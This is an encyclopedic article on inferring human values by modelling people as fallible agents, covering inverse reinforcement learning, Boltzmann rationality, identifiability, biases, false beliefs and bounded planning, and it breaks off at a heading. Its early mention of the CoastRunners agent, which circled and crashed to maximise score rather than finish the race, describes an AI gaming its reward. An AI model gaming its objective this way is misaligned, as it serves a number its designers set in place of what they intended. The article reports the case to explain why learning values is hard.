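# Inferring human values by modelling people as fallible agents

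## Behaviour, goals and ways of describing a person

Researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science try to infer what people want from what they do by modelling them as fallible agents. A fallible agent pursues goals, but with some false beliefs, limited planning or systematic biases. An AI system using this approach looks for the combination of beliefs, desires and errors that best explains a person's behaviour, so that it can serve the desires without repeating the errors. Computer scientists call the core task inverse reinforcement learning, and cognitive scientists call it inverse planning.

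AI researchers are interested in inferring human values largely because people are bad at writing down goals for machines. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward function, which is a numerical description of what to aim for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the example of the game CoastRunners, where a learning agent never finished the course because crashing round in circles earned it a high score. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that, for a task like speaking politely, it is extremely hard to write a reward function that a machine could not maximise in some unintended way. The alternative is to learn the reward function from people. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans credit the computer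 scientist Stuart Russell above all with proposing this as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

### One action, three descriptions

At eight in the morning, a woman pours a cup of coffee in her kitchen and stirs in a spoonful of white crystals from a jar of salt.

Suppose a woman puts a spoonful of salt in her morning coffee. A physicist could describe this fully as muscles contracting, a wrist turning, and a few grams of sodium chloride falling into hot water and dissolving. A program that had recorded her mornings for a year could describe it as a rule that maps inputs to outputs: if it is eight o'clock and the cup is full, she adds one spoonful from the jar on the left. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) calls models of this kind, which capture behaviour as it is, "descriptive". A third description is that she wants sweet coffee and thinks the jar holds sugar.

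Only the last description contains a mistake, because we can't say she made one without saying what she was trying to do. Salt dissolves by the same physical laws as sugar, and the rule about the jar on the left predicted correctly.

Builders of household robots already have to choose between describing a person by goals and by behaviour. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) sorts existing work on unprompted help into systems that infer a person's current goal and plan around it, and systems that predict the person's next actions directly. If a system infers goals from the same starting odds for everyone, it cannot foresee one person's eight o'clock coffee from the time of day. It also has to wait until it is more certain of the goal, and by then it may be too late to help. A system that predicts from habits can look minutes or hours ahead, but it would also help with a habitual mistake,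 such as putting salt in the coffee.

### The physical stance and the intentional stance

*True Believers*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), gives the best-known account of how such descriptions relate. Someone who takes the *physical stance* towards a thing predicts its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the make-up and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

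Dennett starts by assuming that an agent believes the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has allowed it to learn. He also assumes that it has ordinary desires, such as those for food, comfort and the absence of pain, and that it desires whatever it believes to be the best means to them. He treats the agent as perfectly rational at first, then revises this downwards as the case requires. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a woman may wrongly believe that a jar contains sugar because she has found sugar in it every morning for years and doesn't know that somebody refilled it with something else last night.

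Describing people as rational agents lets us make predictions that we could not otherwise make. One might worry that such descriptions are too easy to give, since we can also call a lectern a rational agent that desires above all to stay where it is, and correctly predict that it will stay there. Dennett replies that describing the lectern this way gains us nothing, because we already knew that it would stay put and picked its "desires" to suit.

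Dennett argues that describing people by their beliefs and desires does more than make up for how little physics we can do. He takes up a thought experiment by Robert Nozick, in which Martians can predict every human movement from the motions of particles, without needing to attribute beliefs or desires to anyone. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They can predict the exact path of each finger on the telephone and each vibration of the vocal cords. But according to Dennett, they miss that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. The order is a pattern shared by physically different events, so predicting one of those events doesn't reveal the pattern.

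A perfect physical prediction of a person lists positions and motions, and is complete without mentioning wants. We need wants only when we ask what would have stayed the same if the details had differed. A woman who spoons sugar into her coffee would have used a cube if she had those instead, or gone to the shop if the jar had been empty, and "she wants sweet coffee" covers all these cases. Dennett illustrates the same point with a telephone call in which Mrs Gardner's husband says he is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian who predicts from physics alone can reach the same conclusion only by computing every junction and near miss on the way.

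Dennett holds that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact of the matter about which beliefs and desires they have, so he does not conclude that every person has an exact, complete set. He does think it is an objective fact that the intentional stance breaks down in such cases. This concession matters for any attempt to infer a person's values.

### States, actions, policies and planners

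Researchers usually make the intentional stance computable by starting from a *Markov decision process*. At each moment the world is in some state s, the person takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. In a kitchen, for example, the state might record whether a cup is full and what is in it, and the actions might include pouring and stirring.

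Three further objects describe the person. A *policy*, written π, is a complete rule for what the person does in each state, including states that never come up. A *reward function*, written R, gives a number to each state or action and so describes what the person wants. A *planner*, written p, is the process that turns wants into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann put all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias into the planner, so that

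p(R) = π.

They call a pair (p, R) that satisfies this equation a decomposition of the policy. One decomposition of the salted coffee pairs a liking for sweetness with a planner that trusts the jar. (The false belief has to sit in the planner, because a plain Markov decision process takes the person to see the true state of the world.)

Rewards arrive over time, so a sensible agent looks past the next step. The standard tool for this is the *Q-function*, where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. In this total, each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. A perfectly rational planner picks the action with the highest Q.

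People do not reliably do that, and the most common allowance for it is *Boltzmann rationality*. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)).

The probability of each option is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose that sugared coffee is worth 2 to the woman and plain coffee 1. With β = 1, she takes sugar with probability e² / (e² + e¹), which is about 0.73. With β = 3 the probability is about 0.95, and with β = 0 it is 0.5. For a given β, the probability depends only on the difference between the two values, so adding 10 to both would not change it.

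*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines a version of the formula in which Q assumes optimal behaviour from the next step onwards. Oddly, the modelled person may make a mistake now, but weighs her options as though she will never make another. The formula also treats mistakes as random and more frequent when little is at stake, but mistakes caused by a habit of trusting the wrong jar are neither.

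### From choices to goals

A model of choice runs from wants to actions. Bayes' rule turns it round:

P(R | a, s) ∝ P(a | s, R) × P(R).

The probability of a goal after seeing an action is proportional to how likely the action would be given that goal multiplied by how likely the goal seemed beforehand. Ramachandran and Amir based a version of inverse reinforcement learning on this rule in 2007. Their method combines prior knowledge with an expert's actions and returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess.

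Suppose two hypotheses about the woman are equally likely at the start: sugared coffee is worth 2 to her and plain coffee 1, or the reverse. With β = 1, each sugared cup she chooses multiplies the odds that she prefers sugar by e, about 2.7, and each plain cup divides them by e. One sugared cup raises the probability that she prefers sugar from 0.5 to 0.73. After three sugared cups and one plain one, it is 0.88. A model that allowed no errors could not account for this record, because a flawless chooser with either taste would have chosen the same kind of coffee every time.

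Some current work assumes that people always act rationally and make no mistakes. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) lists this assumption among its limitations.

That is close to how the field began. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked how to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Their basic case supposes that the observer knows the environment and the agent's entire policy, and the task is to find every reward function under which that policy is optimal. The answer is compact. Suppose that rewards attach to states, and let P_π be the table of probabilities for moving between states when the agent follows its policy. The long-run value of the states is then V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Let P_a be the corresponding table for an agent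 that takes action a in every state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)V ≥ 0

in every state. No alternative action, in other words, leads on average to better states than the one the agent takes. These are linear constraints on R, so a computer can handle them easily. The trouble is that far too many reward functions satisfy them.

### What perfect behaviour leaves open

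If every reward is zero, or any other constant, then any behaviour is optimal because no action is better than another. Ng and Russell called this general condition degeneracy. Their heuristic remedy was to prefer, among the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguities by how much they matter. Besides the constant rewards there is rescaling. Multiply every reward by a positive number, or add the same number to all of them, and an optimal agent behaves as before in every possible environment. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same wants, just as a price in dollars and the same price in cents describe one price. They regard this as harmless, and for a single optimal agent that seems right.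 (With a Boltzmann-rational agent and a known β, scale does leave a trace, because larger stakes mean fewer slips. If β is unknown the trace disappears, since doubling the rewards and halving β gives identical choices.)

The ambiguity that matters concerns rewards that the observed behaviour leaves untested. Amin and Singh picture an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, slightly less than x, and go through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the path. Watching the agent in that one maze can't show which is true, so they move the walls. In one rearranged maze, the agent prefers y whenever x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which gives an idea of how much it values each.

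Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter free to design any environment can recover all the rewards, up to scale, in a number of experiments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The method offers the agent a choice between staying in a given state and taking a gamble between the best and worst states, then adjusts the odds until the agent switches. In simulations on ten-by-ten grids with a top reward of 10, the best result from any single maze still had an error above 5 for some square. Nobody can redesign a person's life at will to learn her preferences, and Amin and Singh acknowledge that their unrestricted experimenter is unrealistic.

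Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly what behaviour in one fixed environment leaves undetermined about the reward function when the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β. One remaining ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any function of the state. The person gets a bonus for arriving in a state and loses it on leaving. Over a whole lifetime these gains and losses cancel, except for a term fixed by the starting state, so they don't affect any choice. The two reward functions can still look very different. For example, one might reward simply holding the sugar jar, while in the other the jar is only a step towards sweet coffee. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general spaces.

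The other ambiguity arises when an action has several possible outcomes. Shifting reward from one outcome to another doesn't change behaviour as long as the action's average reward stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the same two ambiguities for a close relative of the Boltzmann model. Neither is harmful while the machine acts in the environment it learned from. But Skalse and colleagues prove that if the odds of the outcomes change, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can be practically arbitrary wherever those odds changed.

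All these results assume the observer has the right planner. Not knowing how the person errs adds a further, worse ambiguity.

### Description length

When many explanations fit the same behaviour, a natural way to choose is to prefer the simplest, meaning the one with the shortest *description length*. An object's description length is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short description, because a one-line loop will print it, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. Policies, reward functions and planners also have description lengths, since each can be written as a string. Description length depends on the programming language. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, the number of bits needed to describe one language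 in the other, but Armstrong and Mindermann stress that this constant can be arbitrarily large and that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. Dennett's view is similar, though he did not write in terms of bits. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his view for AI researchers, describes beliefs and desires as patterns that predict behaviour unusually well for how simple they are.

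### Why not just copy the person?

A machine that only had to behave like the woman in the kitchen could skip all of this and learn her policy directly. People model other people for several purposes, and a model that suits one may be poor for another. An advertiser wants to predict what someone will buy. A company that trains a chatbot on human writing wants good output, even if the model predicts actual writers poorly. Psychologists want to understand how a mind works. Someone trying to learn values wants a model with a part that corresponds to what we ordinarily mean by "what she wants", which a model built to predict purchases or imitate behaviour need not have.

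A machine that knows a person's goals can help her do better than she already does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reward function is more useful than a copied policy when the machine must outperform people, work in new surroundings or be understandable to humans. A machine that copies a woman who mistakenly puts salt in her coffee will add salt too. To do better, it has to know which parts of her behaviour she would want to keep. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which nobody makes a mistake. An assistant watches Alice choose between ice cream and vegetables, but it cannot tell from her choice alone which she enjoys. If she enjoys ice cream, the assistant should look for a healthier kind, and if she enjoys vegetables, it should cook them more often.

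Views differ on how far such inference can go. Those who build models of fallible agents hold that a machine should infer beliefs, desires and errors together, because each can be understood only in light of the others. A related view is that the right model of a person is the one that explains the most behaviour for its complexity, and that the wants in that model are the person's wants. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a person's values cannot be determined from behaviour, even with a preference for simple models, without a further assumption about what counts as a goal or a mistake. More radical critics deny that people have fixed inner values to recover. Another approach is to train a machine to predict what people will approve of, without making any claim about the values behind the approval.

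## The case for inferring beliefs, desires and errors together

The main argument for inferring beliefs, desires and errors together is that people tend to repeat their mistakes. Boltzmann rationality allows only for random mistakes, which cancel out over many observations. A false belief or a strong temptation biases a person's choices in the same direction every time, so an observer who models only random mistakes will eventually interpret that bias as a preference.

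*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Suppose that in a model with only random noise, β times the difference in utility between smoking and not smoking is 2. ("Utility" is the economists' word for what a reward function measures.) Each cigarette then multiplies the odds that the person prefers smoking by e², or about 7.4. After a week of one cigarette a day, the odds are over a million to one, so more data makes the error worse. The same model will predict the next cigarette very well, so its accuracy doesn't reveal that it has inferred the opposite of what the person values. Evans and colleagues propose including the bias in the model, so that giving in to temptation becomes a possible explanation for the smoking, alongside liking it.

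Cognitive scientists came to the same approach by asking how people understand one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. They describe this kind of inference as Dennett's assumption of rationality in reverse, in which the observer works back from the act to the beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible. They concede that many mental states could explain any one act, so the observer needs strong prior knowledge of what minds are like.

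Stuart Russell helped to found inverse reinforcement learning on the assumption of optimal behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, calls that assumption "a big limitation" when people are still learning how to get what they want.

### The swapped tins

A man keeps tea in one tin and coffee in another. His flatmate swaps the contents, and later the man opens the tin that used to hold tea. An observer who knows about the swap tries to work out which drink the man wants.

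Suppose that tea and coffee seem equally likely beforehand, and that β times the difference in utility between the drink he wants and the other one is 2. He then opens the tin that he thinks holds the drink he wants with probability

e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88,

and opens the other by a slip with probability 0.12.

Take first a model that assumes true beliefs. It treats the man as knowing that the old tea tin now holds coffee. He would open it with probability 0.88 if he wanted coffee and 0.12 if he wanted tea, so by Bayes' rule the probability that he wants coffee is

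(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

Now suppose a model assigns a 90% probability that he did not see the swap. For each of the four combinations of desire and belief, the last column shows the prior probability multiplied by the probability of the act under that combination, divided by the total of these products.

| He wants | Saw the swap? | Probability beforehand | Probability of opening the old tea tin | Probability afterwards |
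|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | No | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Tea | Yes | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Coffee | No | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Coffee | Yes | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

The two rows for tea add up to 80%. The same act, with the same β and the same prior over drinks, has gone from strong evidence for coffee to strong evidence for tea. If q is the probability that he missed the swap, the general formula is

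P(wants tea | opens the old tea tin) = 0.88q + 0.12(1 − q).

At q = 0.5 this comes to exactly 0.5, so an observer learns nothing from the act about the man's desire alone. The observer does learn about his desire and belief together, because there is now a 0.88 probability that either he wants tea and missed the swap, or he wants coffee and saw it. If the flatmate then mentions that the man was out at the time, the probability that he wants tea rises from 0.5 to 0.88. An observer who had kept only the probability that he wants tea, and not how it depends on his belief, could not make that update.

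Suppose q is 0.9 again, and the man looks into the tin, puts the lid back and opens the other one. He now knows what both tins hold, so the second act multiplies the odds of tea by e². In the model that includes beliefs, the odds rise from about 4 to 1 to about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. In the model that assumes true beliefs, the second act cancels the first and leaves tea and coffee at 50% each. Under that model, one of the two acts must be a slip, but a man who wanted tea and was mistaken about the tins would naturally do both.

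### Running a model of the person backwards

Researchers first write a *generative model*, which describes how hidden causes such as beliefs and desires produce behaviour, and then use Bayes' rule to infer those causes from observed behaviour.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, split the recipe into three steps. The situation S determines what the person sees, O. What she sees turns her old belief B₀ into a new one, B₁. Her new belief and her desire D then lead to an action A. For a single action, the inversion is

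P(B₀, B₁, D, O, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | O, B₀) × P(O | S) × P(B₀, D, S).

The last factor is the observer's prior, and the other three correspond to planning, learning and seeing. In the tin example, P(O | S) is the probability that the man saw the swap, P(B₁ | O, B₀) is the probability of his new belief about which tin holds what, given what he saw and what he believed before, and P(A | B₁, D) gives the action probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. When a person takes many actions in a row, the new belief at each step becomes the old belief at the next.

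Evans and colleagues describe a whole person by five quantities: her initial beliefs, her utilities, the type of planner she is, how strongly she discounts the future, and how noisily she chooses. They call the bundle θ, and infer all of it at once:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

Each θ is a decomposition in which the utilities are the reward function and everything else belongs to the planner. Inference assigns a probability to each complete decomposition. To learn about the utilities alone, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the decompositions that share them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same procedure to language models so that the estimate of the preferences reflects uncertainty about the errors. That uncertainty would be lost if the researcher first settled on one best-fitting set of errors.

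Evans and colleagues write their agents as short computer programs. One function chooses an action using expected utilities computed by a second function, which calls the first to predict what the agent will do next. The program therefore includes the agent's prediction of her own behaviour, which can be wrong. A researcher can add a bias by editing a line or two of the program, without changing the general-purpose inference software.

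### False beliefs about the world

Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday morning, but it is shut. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) uses this case to show how beliefs and desires trade off. Perhaps Harold wants a book and wrongly thinks the library opens on Sundays. Or he may be almost sure it is shut, but need the book so badly that he goes in case it is open. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may know the library is shut and only want to use the night drop box. A strong desire for a book can explain the walk even if he doubts the library is open, and a weaker desire can explain it if he is more confident, so an observer needs context, such as the hour or the book in his hand, to judge which combination is more likely.

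To model Harold, they replace the Markov decision process with a *partially observable* one. The person no longer sees the true state of the world. She receives observations that depend on it, and keeps a degree of belief b(y) in each way y that the world might be. After an observation o, her belief becomes

b_new(y) ∝ P(o | y) × b_old(y).

She then plans using this belief, which may be false.

In their main example, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit a campus that has only two parking spots. From his office door, a hungry student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to eat Korean food. The best explanation is that he likes Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck might be in the far spot, although no Mexican truck appears in the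 scene. If he had wanted Korean food most, he would have stopped at once, and if he had preferred Lebanese food to Korean, he would have stayed at the far spot.

We cannot reach this conclusion if we model the student as knowing where every truck is. The detour would be pointless for a student with that knowledge, so we could only explain it as a long series of slips. That model also matched human onlookers' guesses less well in Baker and colleagues' comparison. The 2009 work on inverse planning likewise treated agents as if they could see everything in their maze.

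An observer can also use a model of this kind to infer facts about the world. If the student goes round the building and does not come back, an observer who can't see the far spot may conclude that a truck is there and that the student prefers it to the Korean one.

In this model, some behaviour is irrational whatever beliefs and desires an observer attributes to the student. Each step reduces the student's reward by one unit, so a rational student takes the shorter route. Of the 78 scenes that Baker and colleagues generated, five had no rational explanation, because the student took the longer route to look at the hidden spot, and no combination of tastes and beliefs makes that route better. However, these are small worlds with simple penalties for moving. The limit on what beliefs and desires can explain also comes from assuming that the student plans well, so it weakens as the model allows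 for worse planning.

### Temptation and abandoned plans

People also make plans that they later drop. A common model of this is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps in the future counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how impatient the person is. If k = 1 and each step is a day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. On the 30th day she changes her mind and takes the $100. An ordinary discount factor γ can't produce this reversal, because each extra day of delay multiplies the value by the same γ, however far away the reward is.

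Evans and colleagues consider two ways in which such a person might plan. A *naive* planner expects her future self to weigh things as she does now. A *sophisticated* planner knows that her future self will be just as impatient when the temptation is close. Both calculate the expected utility of an action, at delay d from the present, as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)].

The naive and sophisticated planners differ only in how they predict the next action, a′. The naive planner predicts it using a delay of d + 1, while the sophisticated planner uses a delay of 0, which is what she will actually feel at that moment.

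In the restaurant example, Alice and Beth each go out to eat in a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of the same doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest road to the café, passes one of the branches on the way, and eats at that branch. Her route is poor whichever meal she wanted. If she wanted doughnuts, the other branch was closer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Beth takes a longer road that goes nowhere near that branch, and reaches the café.

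For example, suppose that k = 1 and that both women value a doughnut at 5 and the café at 10. The nearer doughnut shop is 4 steps away and the one on the short road is 5. The café is 7 steps away by the short road and 8 by the long one. At the start, the nearer doughnut shop is worth 5/5 = 1 and the café by the short road is worth 10/8 = 1.25, so Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café along the short road. When she reaches the door of the second doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth the full 5 and the café, two steps further on, is worth only 10/3, or about 3.3, so she goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees that the short road would end in a doughnut, which is worth only 5/6 at the start. She takes the long road to the café because it is worth 10/9, or about 1.11, which is more than either doughnut shop.

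Now suppose the observer doesn't know V, the value of the café to Alice. If she is naive with k = 1, setting out for the café means that V/8 > 1, and giving in at the shop means that V/3 < 5, so V lies between 8 and 15. Her choices, including eating the doughnut, are therefore evidence that she values the café more than doughnuts. The full model of Evans and colleagues, which does not fix k in advance, gives the same pattern. Either Alice chooses very noisily, or she is a naive planner who prefers the café, but not by enough to make her walk past the shop.

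False belief could also explain Beth's route. The long road has a noodle shop on it, and if the shop is closed and she may not know it, perhaps she went that way for noodles and settled for the café. Evans and colleagues' inference gives weight to a strong taste for noodles only together with a belief that the shop is open. If she thinks it's closed, her taste for noodles doesn't affect her route, so the observer learns nothing about that taste. When the observer has no earlier evidence of her tastes, false belief and plain preference both come out likelier than temptation, which explains the route only when the utilities fall within a narrow range.

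Evans and colleagues also tested a sequence of three episodes in which an agent eats at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. Counting choices would make doughnuts the favourite, but their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, and slightly more than half of the people they asked agreed. A model without temptation implies that the agent prefers doughnuts and can explain the café visit only as noise. The 0.59 should carry little weight, because it is close to 0.5 and rises when the prior makes very noisy agents less likely. The example does show that a preference for the option a person chooses most often need not be the best explanation of her choices.

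### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

A person can know where everything is and still be wrong about what her own actions will do. Drivers skid on icy roads, and tennis players hit the ball into the net. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model such a person as acting almost optimally in a world that works the way she imagines it. The value of an action becomes

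Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T̂(s′ | s, a),

where V is the value of the next state. T̂ is her own idea of how actions lead from one state to the next, and it replaces the true rule T. She then chooses by the Boltzmann rule.

The observer can't learn T̂ from the outcomes of a person's actions, because those follow T. Only her choices give evidence of what she expected. Reddy and colleagues therefore begin with tasks whose rewards they already know, and search for the T̂ that makes her actions in those tasks most likely. They then use that T̂ to infer her rewards or intentions in new tasks.

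Even with known rewards, many versions of T̂ fit the person's behaviour equally well. In a single navigation task, for example, anything she does is consistent with her believing that every action takes her straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore collect behaviour on several tasks with different targets, since a belief that every action leads to one target can't also explain how she tries to reach another. They can also keep T̂ close to reality by assuming that any outcome she expected is one that some available action would really have produced.

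In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of a user with wrong beliefs about her controls, but recovered them accurately once it used T̂, the learned model of those beliefs. Reddy and colleagues also tested an algorithm that learned the rewards and beliefs together. It did better than chance but much worse than their two-stage method, which learned the beliefs first. They connect this to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about the difficulty of inferring rationality and reward together. The result is a problem for the case for joint inference. The two-stage method did better because the researchers supplied the rewards for its first stage, and nobody can supply a person's values in that way.

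Reddy and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The players crashed constantly, as though they underestimated gravity. The T̂ that best explained their actions was a slower version of the game. The researchers then built an assistant that took each player's input, worked out where the player expected the craft to go, and chose the thruster that would actually send it there. With the assistant, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Nobody knows what the players believed about the game's physics, so this is indirect evidence for the inferred T̂. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft is probably easier for anyone to land.

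### Plans that stop short

Boltzmann rationality assumes that people err only in their final choice. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead model errors in planning in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Their agents plan only a limited way ahead, act on that partial plan, and replan when it runs out or something unexpected happens.

The amount of thinking is a random budget, measured in the number of possible states that the agent examines before it stops. The budget is usually moderate, since very short plans are useless and very long ones costly. The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm. For each state s that it might examine next, the agent adds the cost of getting there to a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Call the sum f(s). The agent examines s with probability proportional to

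exp(−f(s)/ν),

where a larger ν makes the search more haphazard. When the budget runs out, the agent heads for the last state it examined, which will usually be a promising one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues test this on a puzzle in which an agent has to reach one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. In one scene, the agent uses its only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem. It has not noticed that it would need two keys from elsewhere in the maze, and using this one has put the gem permanently out of reach. Methods that assume a goal is always achievable can't explain this action. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method identifies the blue gem as the goal when the agent opens the door. They want machines to recognise how people fail to reach their goals without treating the failure as evidence that they never had those goals.

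Their inference algorithm keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. When the agent moves, the algorithm extends only the plans that have run out, gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move, and drops the poor ones. It occasionally brings back a dropped goal in case later moves have made it plausible. Unlike standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, it doesn't have to solve the complete puzzle for every goal in advance.

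The algorithm saves a lot of time on large problems. On the puzzle with gems, it needed about 3 seconds of preparation, against 3,326 seconds for the standard method. Three-quarters of the way through each path, it ranked the true gem first 74% of the time. The standard method scored 33%, which is no better than guessing among three gems. It reached 80% when the researchers gave it the paths in advance, but someone watching live wouldn't have them. In a small taxi problem with 125 states, the standard method was faster, and it was also more accurate three-quarters of the way through, at 92% against 67%.

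Much of the test data came from the same kind of limited planner that the algorithm assumes, so its scores on human players are more informative. In tests with five volunteers, it ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases on the gem puzzle and in 73% on a word-building puzzle with five possible goals. People's planning seems close enough to noisy, shortened search for the model to be useful on puzzles of this size. But the algorithm chose from a short list of goals that the researchers had written.

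### Imperfect memory

Someone looking for a mislaid phone may search several unlikely places because she no longer remembers where she last used it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) treats this as rational action on a faulty memory. Her memory of what she has seen and done decays over time. At each step she forms the belief that her remaining memories support, and chooses well given that belief. Since an old memory can vanish at any moment, she can't just update her previous belief with each new observation, the way the student with the food trucks does. The model has to recompute her belief from whatever she still remembers.

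Their test is a T-shaped maze. A simulated user starts in a corridor and can look into a room at the bottom to see an object, such as a ball. The user must then go to whichever arm at the top holds the matching object. At every step, the user forgets each remembered sighting of the object with probability θ. With θ = 0.4, a single sighting has an 8% chance of still being remembered after five steps.

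Different values of θ lead to recognisably different behaviour. With perfect memory, the user looks once and walks straight to the correct arm. At 0.4, the user lingers to look several times. At 0.7, the user looks, sets off, forgets and goes back to check. At 1, the user guesses without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory would see the lingering and rechecking as random error or as a preference for being in the room.

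The inference method, a *nested particle filter*, maintains guesses in two layers. The outer layer holds possible values of θ, and for each of these the inner layer holds possible contents of the user's memory. Each time the user acts, the algorithm does the following:

1. It lets every imagined memory decay at its own rate θ and adds the latest observation.
2. It calculates the belief that each imagined memory would support.
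3. It looks up how likely a user with that belief and that θ would be to take the action just observed.
4. It gives more weight to the memories, and the values of θ, that made the action likely.

An exact calculation would have to consider every way a whole history could have decayed, and the computation required grows faster than exponentially with the number of steps. The approximation requires computation that grows only in proportion to the length of the history and the number of guesses in the two layers.

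After 100 steps the average error in θ was 0.0087, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error had fallen by 90% by step 45. When the true value was 0.4, the probabilities wavered for a while between 0.4 and 0.6, because users with those two values behave alike much of the time. Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant to use these estimates. It mostly left users with good memories alone, reminded forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told those with almost no memory which way to go.

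Every user in these tests was simulated, with exactly the kind of memory that the algorithm assumed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users, and that the algorithm knows the rules of the maze in advance. It also knows that the user wants to reach the matching object. The results therefore show that an observer can work out a person's error when it already knows her desire, which is easier than working out both.

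### People who are still finding out what they like

Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier models of suboptimal people, including those of Evans and Reddy, assume that a person's policy stays fixed. But someone new to a film service may try many genres before learning she likes thrillers best. A service that treats her early choices as preferences will get her preferences wrong.

How much an observer can learn from such a person depends on how she makes mistakes. Suppose first that we know only that she improves, so that her average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can then keep track of her favourite by assuming that her latest choice is the best one. No method can guarantee more, because every method will keep getting some learner's other preferences wrong, however long the observer watches.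 For example, a viewer who settles on thrillers and never watches anything else doesn't reveal whether comedies are her second choice.

Now suppose that her estimates of what she likes converge on the truth, and that she always chooses by the Boltzmann rule with a known β. An observer who counts her choices can then recover the relative values of all the options. If she still occasionally picks a comedy, and more rarely a horror film, how often she picks each one shows how the genres compare. Where noise really is random, it gives the observer information that a perfect chooser's choices would not, although random noise is a poor model of a smoker's relapses.

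### Computation and the list of biases

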